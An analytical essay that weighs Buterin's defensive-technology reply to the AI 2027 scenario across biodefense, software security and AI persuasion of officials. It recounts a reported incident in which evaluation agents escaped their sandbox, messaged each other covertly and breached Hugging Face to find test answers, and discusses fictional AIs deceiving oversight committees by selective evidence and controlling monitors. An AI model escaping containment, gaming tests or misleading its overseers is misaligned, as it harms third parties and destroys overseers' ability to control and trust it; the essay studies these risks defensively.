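A vaccine or drug that worked against whole families of viruses would save even more time, because doctors could give it out before anyone had identified the threat. Researchers are working on such products, but in 2026 doctors still mostly protect people from respiratory viruses one disease at a time. Buterin expects the world of AI 2027 to go much further, with instructions for adjusting the immune system to each new pathogen and a wearable device that prints and injects whatever its owner needs. Kokotajlo didn't dispute that such devices would be possible, and said he would expect them if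 an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones.

### The attack in the scenario

The best experiment so far on whether AI helps amateurs with laboratory biology found much less benefit than the outside evaluator finds in AI 2027. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks (5.2 percent with AI, 6.6 percent without). The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026 and almost no evidence about a superintelligence with its own laboratories.

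Consensus-1 has those laboratories, and it releases a dozen weapons in major cities at once, so it doesn't depend on one outbreak spreading from a single place. R describes how a disease spreads from people who already have it, so a low R doesn't limit how many people an attacker can infect directly.

When R is below 1, each direct infection leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the original one. If R is 0.8, a million direct infections would lead to five million cases, an enormous disaster but less than a tenth of a percent of humanity. With an R of 3, the same attack could reach nearly everyone. If defenses kept R below 1, an attacker who wanted to reach most of humanity would therefore have to infect a large share of people directly. That would protect people well from a terrorist group, but less well from Consensus-1, whose robots could reach far more people directly.

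Some of these defenses also work better than others against direct exposure. Filters reduce how much of a pathogen people breathe in indoors, whatever its source, but quarantine doesn't help someone the attacker has already infected.

This is why so much depends on early detection. The weapon in AI 2027 has to infect almost everyone before anyone notices, because people who know about it can put on respirators, keep apart and start work on a treatment. Buterin argues that widespread sequencing would make such silent spread very implausible. He has a point, because the long silent phase that defeats symptom-based testing also gives sewage laboratories more time to detect the infection. If they raise the alarm when one person in a thousand is infected, the rest still have a chance to protect themselves.

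But the laboratories would have to be in or near the right cities, and 27 American sites are not a global network. An alarm also does little for people already infected unless there is a treatment, or for anyone else unless they have equipment ready and believe the warning.

They would also have to trust the software. SecureBio now gives the suspicious sequences its system flags to frontier AI models, which handle the clear-cut cases and have cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent. This is sensible in 2026, and it is just the kind of AI-assisted defense d/acc calls for. In the race ending, though, the attacker controls the frontier models. A detection network that relied on them in 2030 could fail to report the engineered pathogen while still detecting natural ones such as measles.

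Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy the misaligned AIs might choose, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubted whether such a rival would exist.

### Mirror life, drones and shelters

Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues that neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in AI 2027, and that it is easier to see how people might defend against them.

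Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Nobody has made one. Many of the body's defenses recognize molecules by their shape, so they might not detect a mirror-image bacterium. Predators that normally keep bacteria in check might have the same problem. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues wrote that the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create them unless strong new evidence shows they would be safe.

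The R0 arithmetic doesn't apply to a mirror bacterium that could grow in soil and water. It would not need to pass from person to person, so quarantining the sick would not stop it. Buterin is probably right that it would be slower than the attack in the scenario, which would give people more time to respond. But unlike an epidemic, which ends when it runs out of people to infect, a bacterium established in the environment might never go away, so defenses against it would have to work indefinitely.

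Physical barriers look more promising than medicine because they don't depend on recognizing the threat. A filter traps a particle of a given size whatever its molecules look like. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that governments should prepare protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers safe in even the worst pandemic. If the people who run power, water and food distribution can keep working, everyone else can stay at home for much longer.

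Good respirators already exist. Under American workplace rules, well-fitted half-mask respirators are rated to cut the contaminants a wearer breathes in by a factor of 10, and full-face versions by a factor of 50. Combined with air four times cleaner, a half-mask would give a factor of 40, more than twice that of Buterin's whole stack, and it would work even if nobody had identified the pathogen. Governments can also buy respirators years in advance, unlike vaccines. The limitation is again coverage. People take respirators off to eat and sleep, and they won't put them on until they know there is a threat, so early detection matters here too.

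Shelters can provide filtered air when people can't wear masks. Fans push the air into a sealed room, keeping the pressure slightly higher inside than outside so that any leak blows outward. A few rooms like this could protect a small community against a disease, and a simple version at home might protect a family. Against mirror life, the occupants would also need safe food and water for years, so a shelter would have to be more like a small self-sufficient town.

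None of this equipment stops drones. People would need physical screens, sensors and interceptors to stop them, and in AI 2027 the interceptors belong to militaries that the misaligned AIs advise. Even if a shelter kept the disease out perfectly, its occupants would still need someone outside to deal with the drones.

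## Could critical software be made secure against a superintelligent attacker?

The virus detectors and drone interceptors in Buterin's plan run on software, and so do the factories that would make the vaccines. All of it would be useless if Consensus-1 could hack it. Many security professionals believe that a good enough attacker always gets in. In their view, defenders can only fix flaws quickly as they are found, and deter attackers by keeping a stock of undisclosed flaws for retaliation. But Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense, and that a world developing technology as fast as AI 2027's could reach it. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view in the field.

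Attackers usually break into a program by exploiting a mistake in it. Each version contains a finite number of mistakes, and its developer can look for them before anyone else has a copy. Attackers do well today partly because looking for mistakes takes skilled people a long time. An AI tool might find them cheaply and better than any human. Buterin concedes that if only attackers have such a tool, they will find lots of flaws. But if everyone has it, developers can run it automatically on every change and hold back the release until it finds nothing more. An attacker who runs the same tool on the finished program will then find nothing either.

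This works only if the developer's tool is nearly as good as the attacker's, and how close it has to be depends on the size of the program. If a large program has 3,000 flaws, the developer's tool finds 99 percent of them, and the attacker's tool finds half of the rest, the attacker has 15 ways in. If a small program has ten flaws, the same two tools leave the attacker an average of 0.05 ways in, or one for every twenty such programs. Much of the case for Buterin's end state therefore depends on reducing the amount of code that must be free of flaws.

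### Proofs, sandboxes and small cores

Testers run a program on many inputs and watch for misbehavior, but an attacker looks for an input they didn't try. Formal verification addresses this by covering every possible input. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do, and then prove mathematically that the code always meets it. Another program, called a proof checker, checks each step of the proof.

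Suppose a program stores each incoming message in a space that holds 100 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, a longer message may overwrite neighboring memory. Testers might try messages of 50, 100 and 101 characters. A proof would show that no message of any length can make the program write outside that space.

Because the checker rejects wrong proofs, people could in principle accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand the specification. However, one commenter on Kokotajlo's repost expected a superintelligence to exploit flaws in the checker or in its human readers.

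Few developers use such proofs, because they take so much work. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). The kernel had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the proof took about twenty person-years. Buterin expects AI to make these proofs routine.

Sandboxing reduces the number of proofs needed. A sandbox lets a program reach only certain files and network connections. Web browsers run each site's code in a sandbox, so a flaw in the part that displays pictures doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the whole computer. Engineers can then concentrate on the trusted core, which is the code that enforces the sandbox and anything else the system's security depends on. Even many bugs in the remaining code won't put the system at risk as long as the sandbox holds.

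The core also has to run on a chip, and a proof about code is worthless if the chip does something else. Buyers can't normally check that a chip contains what its maker claims. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so IRIS, a project that Buterin mentions, lets an owner photograph a chip's internal layout through its back without destroying the chip. The pictures can reveal large alterations, but not individual transistors in a modern chip. Buterin treats IRIS as a starting point. He expects that manufacturers of critical chips will have to design their production lines so that the chips can be inspected later. The same technology could help countries verify a treaty on AI hardware, which he wants anyway.

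### How many flaws would be left?

Buterin supports his forecast with a trendline of bugs per 1,000 lines of code, assuming developers use the best security techniques. The trendline is weak evidence because it comes from a survey written by GPT Deep Research, an AI research tool, and the essay doesn't discuss the underlying studies or how they counted bugs.

A more careful graph would still be hard to interpret. People can only count the flaws they have found, so a falling count might mean better code or less searching, and a better search tool could raise the count even while the code improves. Many bugs are also useless to an attacker. If flaws per line fall tenfold while programs grow tenfold, the attacker has as many flaws to choose from as before. Buterin himself expects companies to use much of their improved engineering to write more code.

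Still, flaw density helps show what securing software would require. If good developers got down to 0.1 exploitable flaws per 1,000 lines (an invented figure), a system of 30 million lines would have 3,000 of them, and a trusted core of 10,000 lines would have about one. The table adds some widely used open-source programs, with sizes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), and shows the effect of a further hundredfold improvement.

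| Code | Lines | Flaws at 0.1 per 1,000 lines | Flaws at 0.001 per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trusted core (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| libexif, which reads data stored in photos | 16,000 | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| curl, which transfers data over networks | 240,000 | 24 | 0.24 |
| systemd, which manages services on Linux | 740,000 | 74 | 0.74 |
| Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic | 4.9 million | 490 | 4.9 |
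| Large system (hypothetical) | 30 million | 3,000 | 30 |

These are averages. If flaws occur at random, a core with an average of one flaw has a 37 percent chance of having none. To raise that chance to 90 percent, engineers would have to cut the density of flaws about tenfold for the core and about 28,000-fold for the 30-million-line system.

Buterin only needs the sensors, filters and interceptors to depend on small, secure cores. This is much more achievable than securing all software, but only if engineers correctly identify everything that belongs in the core.

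### What a proof leaves out

Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to survive. The first arises when human intentions are too complicated for engineers to state exactly, so code that follows their instructions does the wrong thing. The second will remain in software that isn't critical to security, where companies would rather have more features or lower costs. He argues that neither kind matters to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

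He is probably right about non-critical software, as long as it is reliably separated from critical software. The problem of wrong specifications is harder to dismiss. Suppose a city's interceptor drones have flawless code, and the specification lets them fire only on orders signed by police headquarters. An attacker could feed headquarters false radar images, or talk the officer on duty into signing. The drones would then carry out an order that nobody should have given, and the attacker would have defeated the defense without breaching the specification or taking full control of the machine.

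He says little about equipment that already exists. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, American officials have noted vulnerabilities in everything from old weapon systems to logistics and infrastructure networks, and earlier hacking contests and reward programs found thousands. Proving that old code is correct means working out what it was supposed to do, often long after the people who wrote it have left. Replacing the code may be easier, but a water company, for example, can't shut down its pumps for a year to do so.

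Hardware can also fail without anyone tampering with it. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. These flaws could make a program leak secrets even if it was correct by every ordinary standard. Photographs of the chips would not have revealed the flaws, because the chips matched their designs.

Insiders can also add flaws deliberately. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes "Jia Tan", a contributor who tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool found in several versions of Linux. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. XZ has around 41,000 lines, so at the density in the example it would have about four accidental flaws. That estimate doesn't include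 deliberate flaws, and an insider can add as many of those as reviewers fail to notice.

Open AI tools that review every change might well catch the next Jia Tan. They would be less useful if the insider were the AI doing the reviewing, as at OpenBrain, where Agent-4 runs cybersecurity.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

The best controlled test of AI as a software defender is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credit.

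In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 real ones. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

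The number of missed flaws is usually unknown, but here it can be measured because the flaws were planted. The systems missed nine, or 14 percent. At that rate, about 430 of the 3,000 flaws in the large hypothetical system would survive. Any single team's system would probably have missed more, since the 54 flaws found are all the teams' finds combined. On the other hand, the systems used AI models from mid-2025, and later models may miss fewer.

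The contest was also easier than real defense in some ways. Most of the planted flaws imitated ones developers had found in the past, and the programs came with ready-made entry points for testing. So the contest doesn't show how well the systems would handle a kind of flaw nobody has thought of, which is what people worry about with a superintelligent attacker.

DARPA offered finalists bonuses for using their tools on critically important software outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The organizers also arranged for the teams to release all seven systems as open source. This is close to what Buterin hopes for, because a small developer can now run much the same bug-finder as a large company if it can pay for the computing.

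The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has tried something similar on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search a test version of its research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several real ones, including an error in the cloud settings that would have let attackers impersonate other users. The staff had previously missed this error, even though the institute studies how AI attacks computers and they presumably took more care than most.

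Installing a patch now often takes longer than finding the flaw and writing the fix. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped run the contest, said that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A patch written in 45 minutes does little to protect a hospital that installs it sixteen months later. Publishing the patch can even put that hospital at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

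One response is to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to a group of defensive partners under a program called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the cost of Anthropic's effort to secure critical software at more than $100 million.

How much a head start helps depends on its length. Open models match the cyber performance of closed ones after four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That lead would give most sectors time to patch, but not hospitals. Restricting access also conflicts with the open access Buterin argues for. The volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program may have the greatest need for the best bug-finder, but a list of selected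 partners can easily leave them out.

### How well AI attacks networks

AISI has also tested how well models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But it got stuck on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment.

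The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from its earlier result, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the gap between the two models could easily be luck, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" by any model is less likely to be.

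The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure how long a task they could reliably complete.

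These results are weak evidence about well-defended systems. In the ranges, the model starts with network access, nobody watches for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but says it can't tell whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one. AISI is building ranges with active defenses to find out.

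OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own model on September 1, 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Astra was its first model to reach that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities.

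A developer's rating of its own model isn't independent evidence, and developers may gain from making their models sound powerful. Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions about 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030, or about an attacker that, like Consensus-1, waits until its odds are good.

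### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to their test.

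About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages, according to the investigation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on dozens of its servers and obtain some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

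The agents' escape shows why it is hard to keep a trusted core small. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents still needed to install software, so it let them use a shared service that supplied approved packages. Because that service could reach the internet, it became part of the trusted core, and a flaw in it could let the agents out. It was a large commercial product designed to distribute software, not to contain determined hackers.

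Patching didn't fix the problem. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 after finding that agents had gained administrator access. It removed credentials, blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The next day, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw in the same product and regained internet access.

This supports Buterin's preference for secure design over endless repairs, but also shows how far real defenses are from what he describes. The agents defeated ordinary software at two technically sophisticated companies, not a small, formally verified core. Most of the world would be relying on ordinary software if an attack came soon.

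Many of the failures were organizational and had nothing to do with code. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how important this was. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI took eleven days from when the agents regained internet access to notice the activity that led it to stop them. The outside investigation covers only part of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events up to July 13, so the account of how OpenAI caught the agents is mostly its own.

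Hugging Face noticed sooner, partly because a language model that sorts security alerts helped to flag the intrusion within days. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt at this analysis failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. This supports Buterin's view that defenders need capable AI under their own control.

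The attackers were also easier to catch than a superintelligence would be. OpenAI found that they got in one another's way, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer they needed, because they misunderstood what the test's grader checked. A week before the breach, agents had generated so much traffic that they crashed the package service. They still got a long way because they were numerous and persistent. Attackers that were also stealthy might not have triggered an alarm at either company.

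OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent layers, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It also recommends that organizations continuously attack their own systems with their own AI agents, because a guarantee that was true last month may fail after a few unrelated changes. This advice is sensible for 2026, but the agents that broke out were OpenAI's own, and a company that followed it in AI 2027 would be using Agent-4, the misaligned AI it needs to contain, to test its security.

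### Who do the copies work for?

As mentioned earlier, Buterin's reply to people who think all this is too optimistic is that a superintelligence that couldn't write secure code would be much weaker than AI 2027 supposes. He has in mind 100 million copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, which would be enough labor. At that speed, a single copy could do the twenty person-years of work behind the seL4 proof in about three days.

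But the copies could be good attackers even if they failed to secure everything. A defender has to deal with every usable flaw, including those in old chips and in officials' habits, while an attacker may need only one. An AI could be superb at finding flaws and still have no way to make a forty-year-old pump controller safe. Buterin's reply is much stronger for a new, small core on simple hardware. It is hard to see why a superintelligence trying to secure one would fail.

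In the race ending, though, the misaligned AIs control the copies that would write secure software, and they aren't trying to protect people. They could write highly secure code for their own data centers and robot factories and give everyone else code that was good but less secure. An advantage for defenders would then protect Consensus-1 from anyone trying to break in and shut it down. Buterin's argument doesn't show that the public would have the secure software needed to benefit from that advantage.

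People might then have to rely on software they had secured earlier. Formal proofs have an advantage over most defenses because they don't get weaker as the attacker gets smarter. A proof that correctly covers every possible input covers the inputs a superintelligence would think of. A core that engineers verified in 2027 could still be sound in 2030, as long as the specification was right, the hardware worked correctly and nobody had changed the code.

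AI 2027 leaves some time for this work. Between March and September 2027, before Agent-4 arrives, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which isn't fully honest but doesn't scheme against the company. Its copies are equivalent to 50,000 top coders working at thirty times normal speed, so in six months they do about 750,000 coder-years of work. One percent of that, 7,500 coder-years, would be enough to verify about 375 cores of 10,000 lines each at the rate of the seL4 proof. This assumes that Agent-3 is as good at proofs as it is at coding, and that the work can be split among the copies without losing efficiency. People would also have to write the specifications and get the finished cores into real equipment. Nobody in the story tries this, and OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to speed up AI research instead.

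## Could decision-makers be protected from AI persuasion?

Secure software does little to protect a city if its officials tell engineers to switch the software off. To keep people willing to defend themselves, Buterin proposes a more varied information environment and a personal AI that helps its owner judge claims made by other AIs.

### Buterin's two remedies

Buterin thinks the internet is already fragmenting as people move on from Twitter, and he welcomes this even though it is chaotic. If people get their news and advice from many independent sources, a persuader has to win over or deceive each source.

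The sources have to be independent for this to work. Suppose an official consults three AI advisers, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly telling her that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, all three mislead her less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three run on the same model, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. The officials in AI 2027 are closer to the second case, because Agent-5 designed many of the AIs they can choose from.

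The personal AI would run on its owner's device and be explicitly loyal to them. Buterin's example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and can check web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He thinks such tools could become much more personal and powerful, and that developers could test them in existing markets such as protection from scams. Eventually, he wants a superintelligent persuader to face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer".

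Message Checker has an easier task, because a link either leads to a scam or it doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether a trusted adviser's counsel is slanted. Running locally also makes it harder for the analyzer to be nearly as strong as the persuader. A phone could not run anything like the 400,000 linked copies of Agent-5 at OpenBrain, though a government ministry with its own servers would have a better chance of running a strong enough analyzer.

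Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult on the scenario's schedule. Failing that, he would equip the people who make the important decisions: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. He thinks protecting these people in time might be enough, because everything important in AI 2027 happens within about one election cycle. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

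### How Agent-5 wins trust

In AI 2027, Agent-5 can persuade decision-makers without irresistible arguments because many important people already believe a plausible story about why they should trust it. It supplies them with arguments and evidence for that story, and makes sure no evidence appears that would lead OpenBrain's oversight committee to call a halt. The committee is easy to persuade because it decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

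Agent-5 is also extremely useful. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day, often through a charismatic video avatar. Within a few months, losing access would feel to senior officials like losing both their laptop and their best friend.

The table lists some of Agent-5's methods and the difficulty each would pose for a tool that checks messages.

| What Agent-5 does | Why a message checker would struggle |
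|---|---|
| Gives the committee reassuring evidence and keeps worrying evidence from appearing | The missing evidence isn't in any message |
| Gives better and faster advice than anyone else | The advice is good, so there is nothing to flag |
| Plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests | The checker has to know which arguments are missing |
| Trades favors among politicians | The pattern is visible only across several private conversations |
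| Warns the US military that China is building terrifying weapons | The warning comes true, because China's AI gives Beijing the same warning and both countries arm |

An AI could mislead an official by choosing which true results to show her, and a fact-checker would find no errors. Suppose there are sixteen independent test results on whether the AI is trustworthy. Eight are reassuring, each twice as likely if the AI is trustworthy, and eight are worrying, each twice as likely if it isn't. If she starts out 50 percent confident that the AI is trustworthy, she should still be at 50 percent after seeing all sixteen. But if the AI shows her all eight reassuring results and only two of the worrying ones, and she takes them at face value, her confidence rises to about 98 percent (odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1).

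She could guard against this without a superintelligent helper, by choosing the tests in advance and insisting on seeing every result. But someone she trusts would have to run the tests, and in the race ending Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. She lacks independent access to the evidence, and a helper that is better at reading Agent-5's messages can't give her that.

### How persuasive is AI already?

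In text conversations, AI already persuades people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the two in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a nonpolitical chat.

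| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. AI's lead over them was only slightly smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), so expertise alone may not protect officials very well.

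AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

An official could partly protect herself by accepting only short memos from an AI, though she would lose much of what makes it useful. A word limit also wouldn't help much against an AI that people trust because its advice keeps proving right.

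An obvious use for Buterin's analyzer is to check a persuader's claims during the conversation. Nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, but another AI might be able to. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods by themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt it had lied or made things up.

But catching falsehoods might remove only a small part of the persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. It estimated that the most persuasive setups would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. Across the rhetorical strategies in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. On those figures, a perfect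 fact-checker would remove six or seven claims and reduce the shift by about 2 points, to almost 14.

This estimate is rough, because 0.3 is a correlation and people who saw a checker catch several falsehoods might stop trusting the other claims. But another result from the 2025 experiments supports the same conclusion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. A misaligned AI might therefore gain little by lying to officials when it could choose among true claims.

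Tailoring arguments to the individual also helped less than many people feared. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. But Agent-5 would know far more about an official than these models knew about their participants, because it would have spent hours a day talking to her.

The effects of a single conversation also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It is unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, which matters more for officials who use the same AI every day.

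Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another paper by members of the group, found no correlation between how much a model changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behavior. A tool that prevents AI from changing an official's opinions might therefore not prevent it from changing her vote.

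### Do warnings and checkers work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments on Kokotajlo's repost why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots). He saw the lack of one as evidence that defenses don't usually arrive before the harm. Researchers had shown by 2024 that conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but he was right that protection from AI persuasion had received little attention. The most relevant trials appeared only in 2026.

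A warning is the easiest protection to provide. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political issue with an AI instructed to change their mind. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that a model may emphasize one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in opinion by about half (48 percent, with a confidence interval of 37 to 60). They didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

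The paper has not yet gone through peer review, but it is encouraging because the warning covers selective information. Halving the shift may not be enough, though. In the example of the sixteen tests, it would leave the official 74 percent confident in the AI, when all the evidence supports only 50 percent.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of Buterin's analyzer. The study tested an interface called DISARM with 488 people, who asked an AI for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, DISARM marked manipulative passages during the conversation, explained the tactics and suggested what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less toward the AI's objective than those of participants without DISARM.

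This shows that help during a conversation can work very well against some kinds of manipulation. But Smith and colleagues had built the manipulative AI, so they knew its goal. An official's analyzer would have to work out the AI's goal, possibly from advice that was excellent on almost every subject. DISARM screens for tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and Agent-5 could manage without most of these.

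The tool also helps only if people pay attention to it. In a pilot with 12 users, an early version of DISARM had a side panel listing every tactic so far, and hardly anyone used it. They paid more attention to short tags directly under the AI's messages. A busy minister would probably behave the same way.

Weaker forms of disclosure have done badly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 people in a realistic shopping task where some of the AIs steered customers toward sponsored products. Only 22 percent of the main persuasion group noticed any bias, and labels like those on shopping sites didn't seem to solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that earlier research hasn't found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Perhaps people skim past a label but think about an explanation.

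Too much suspicion would also be harmful, because an official who distrusted every AI would ignore her own analyzer. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a promising approach in which people role-play the training of a language model. Participants became less susceptible to AI persuasion and showed signs of greater discernment, rather than rejecting whatever the AI said.

No published trial appears to have tested Buterin's scenario, in which officials rely on a strong AI for months while a slightly weaker one checks its advice. No one seems to have tested a persuader that adapts to the checker, either. The trials of warnings and DISARM used members of the public and AIs far weaker than Agent-5. They support Buterin's view that people can become harder to manipulate, but they provide very little evidence about whether his analyzer would work against a superintelligence.

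### Would officials know which AI to believe?

Kokotajlo accepted Buterin's argument up to the claim that equipping decision-makers with an analyzer would be relatively achievable. He objected that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone". He wrote that OpenBrain has no trustworthy rival of nearly equal strength to supply the analyzer. DeepCent's AI might be strong enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders neither would nor should trust an analyzer from China. He also predicted that nobody would be able to build such tools until 2028, when OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried.

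A personal AI's loyalty could also be a problem if developers measured it by how pleased users were. In AI 2027, Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear when its trainers couldn't check the answer. An official who already believed that Agent-5 was safe might hear that opinion repeated by a personal AI that did the same, and take it as independent confirmation.

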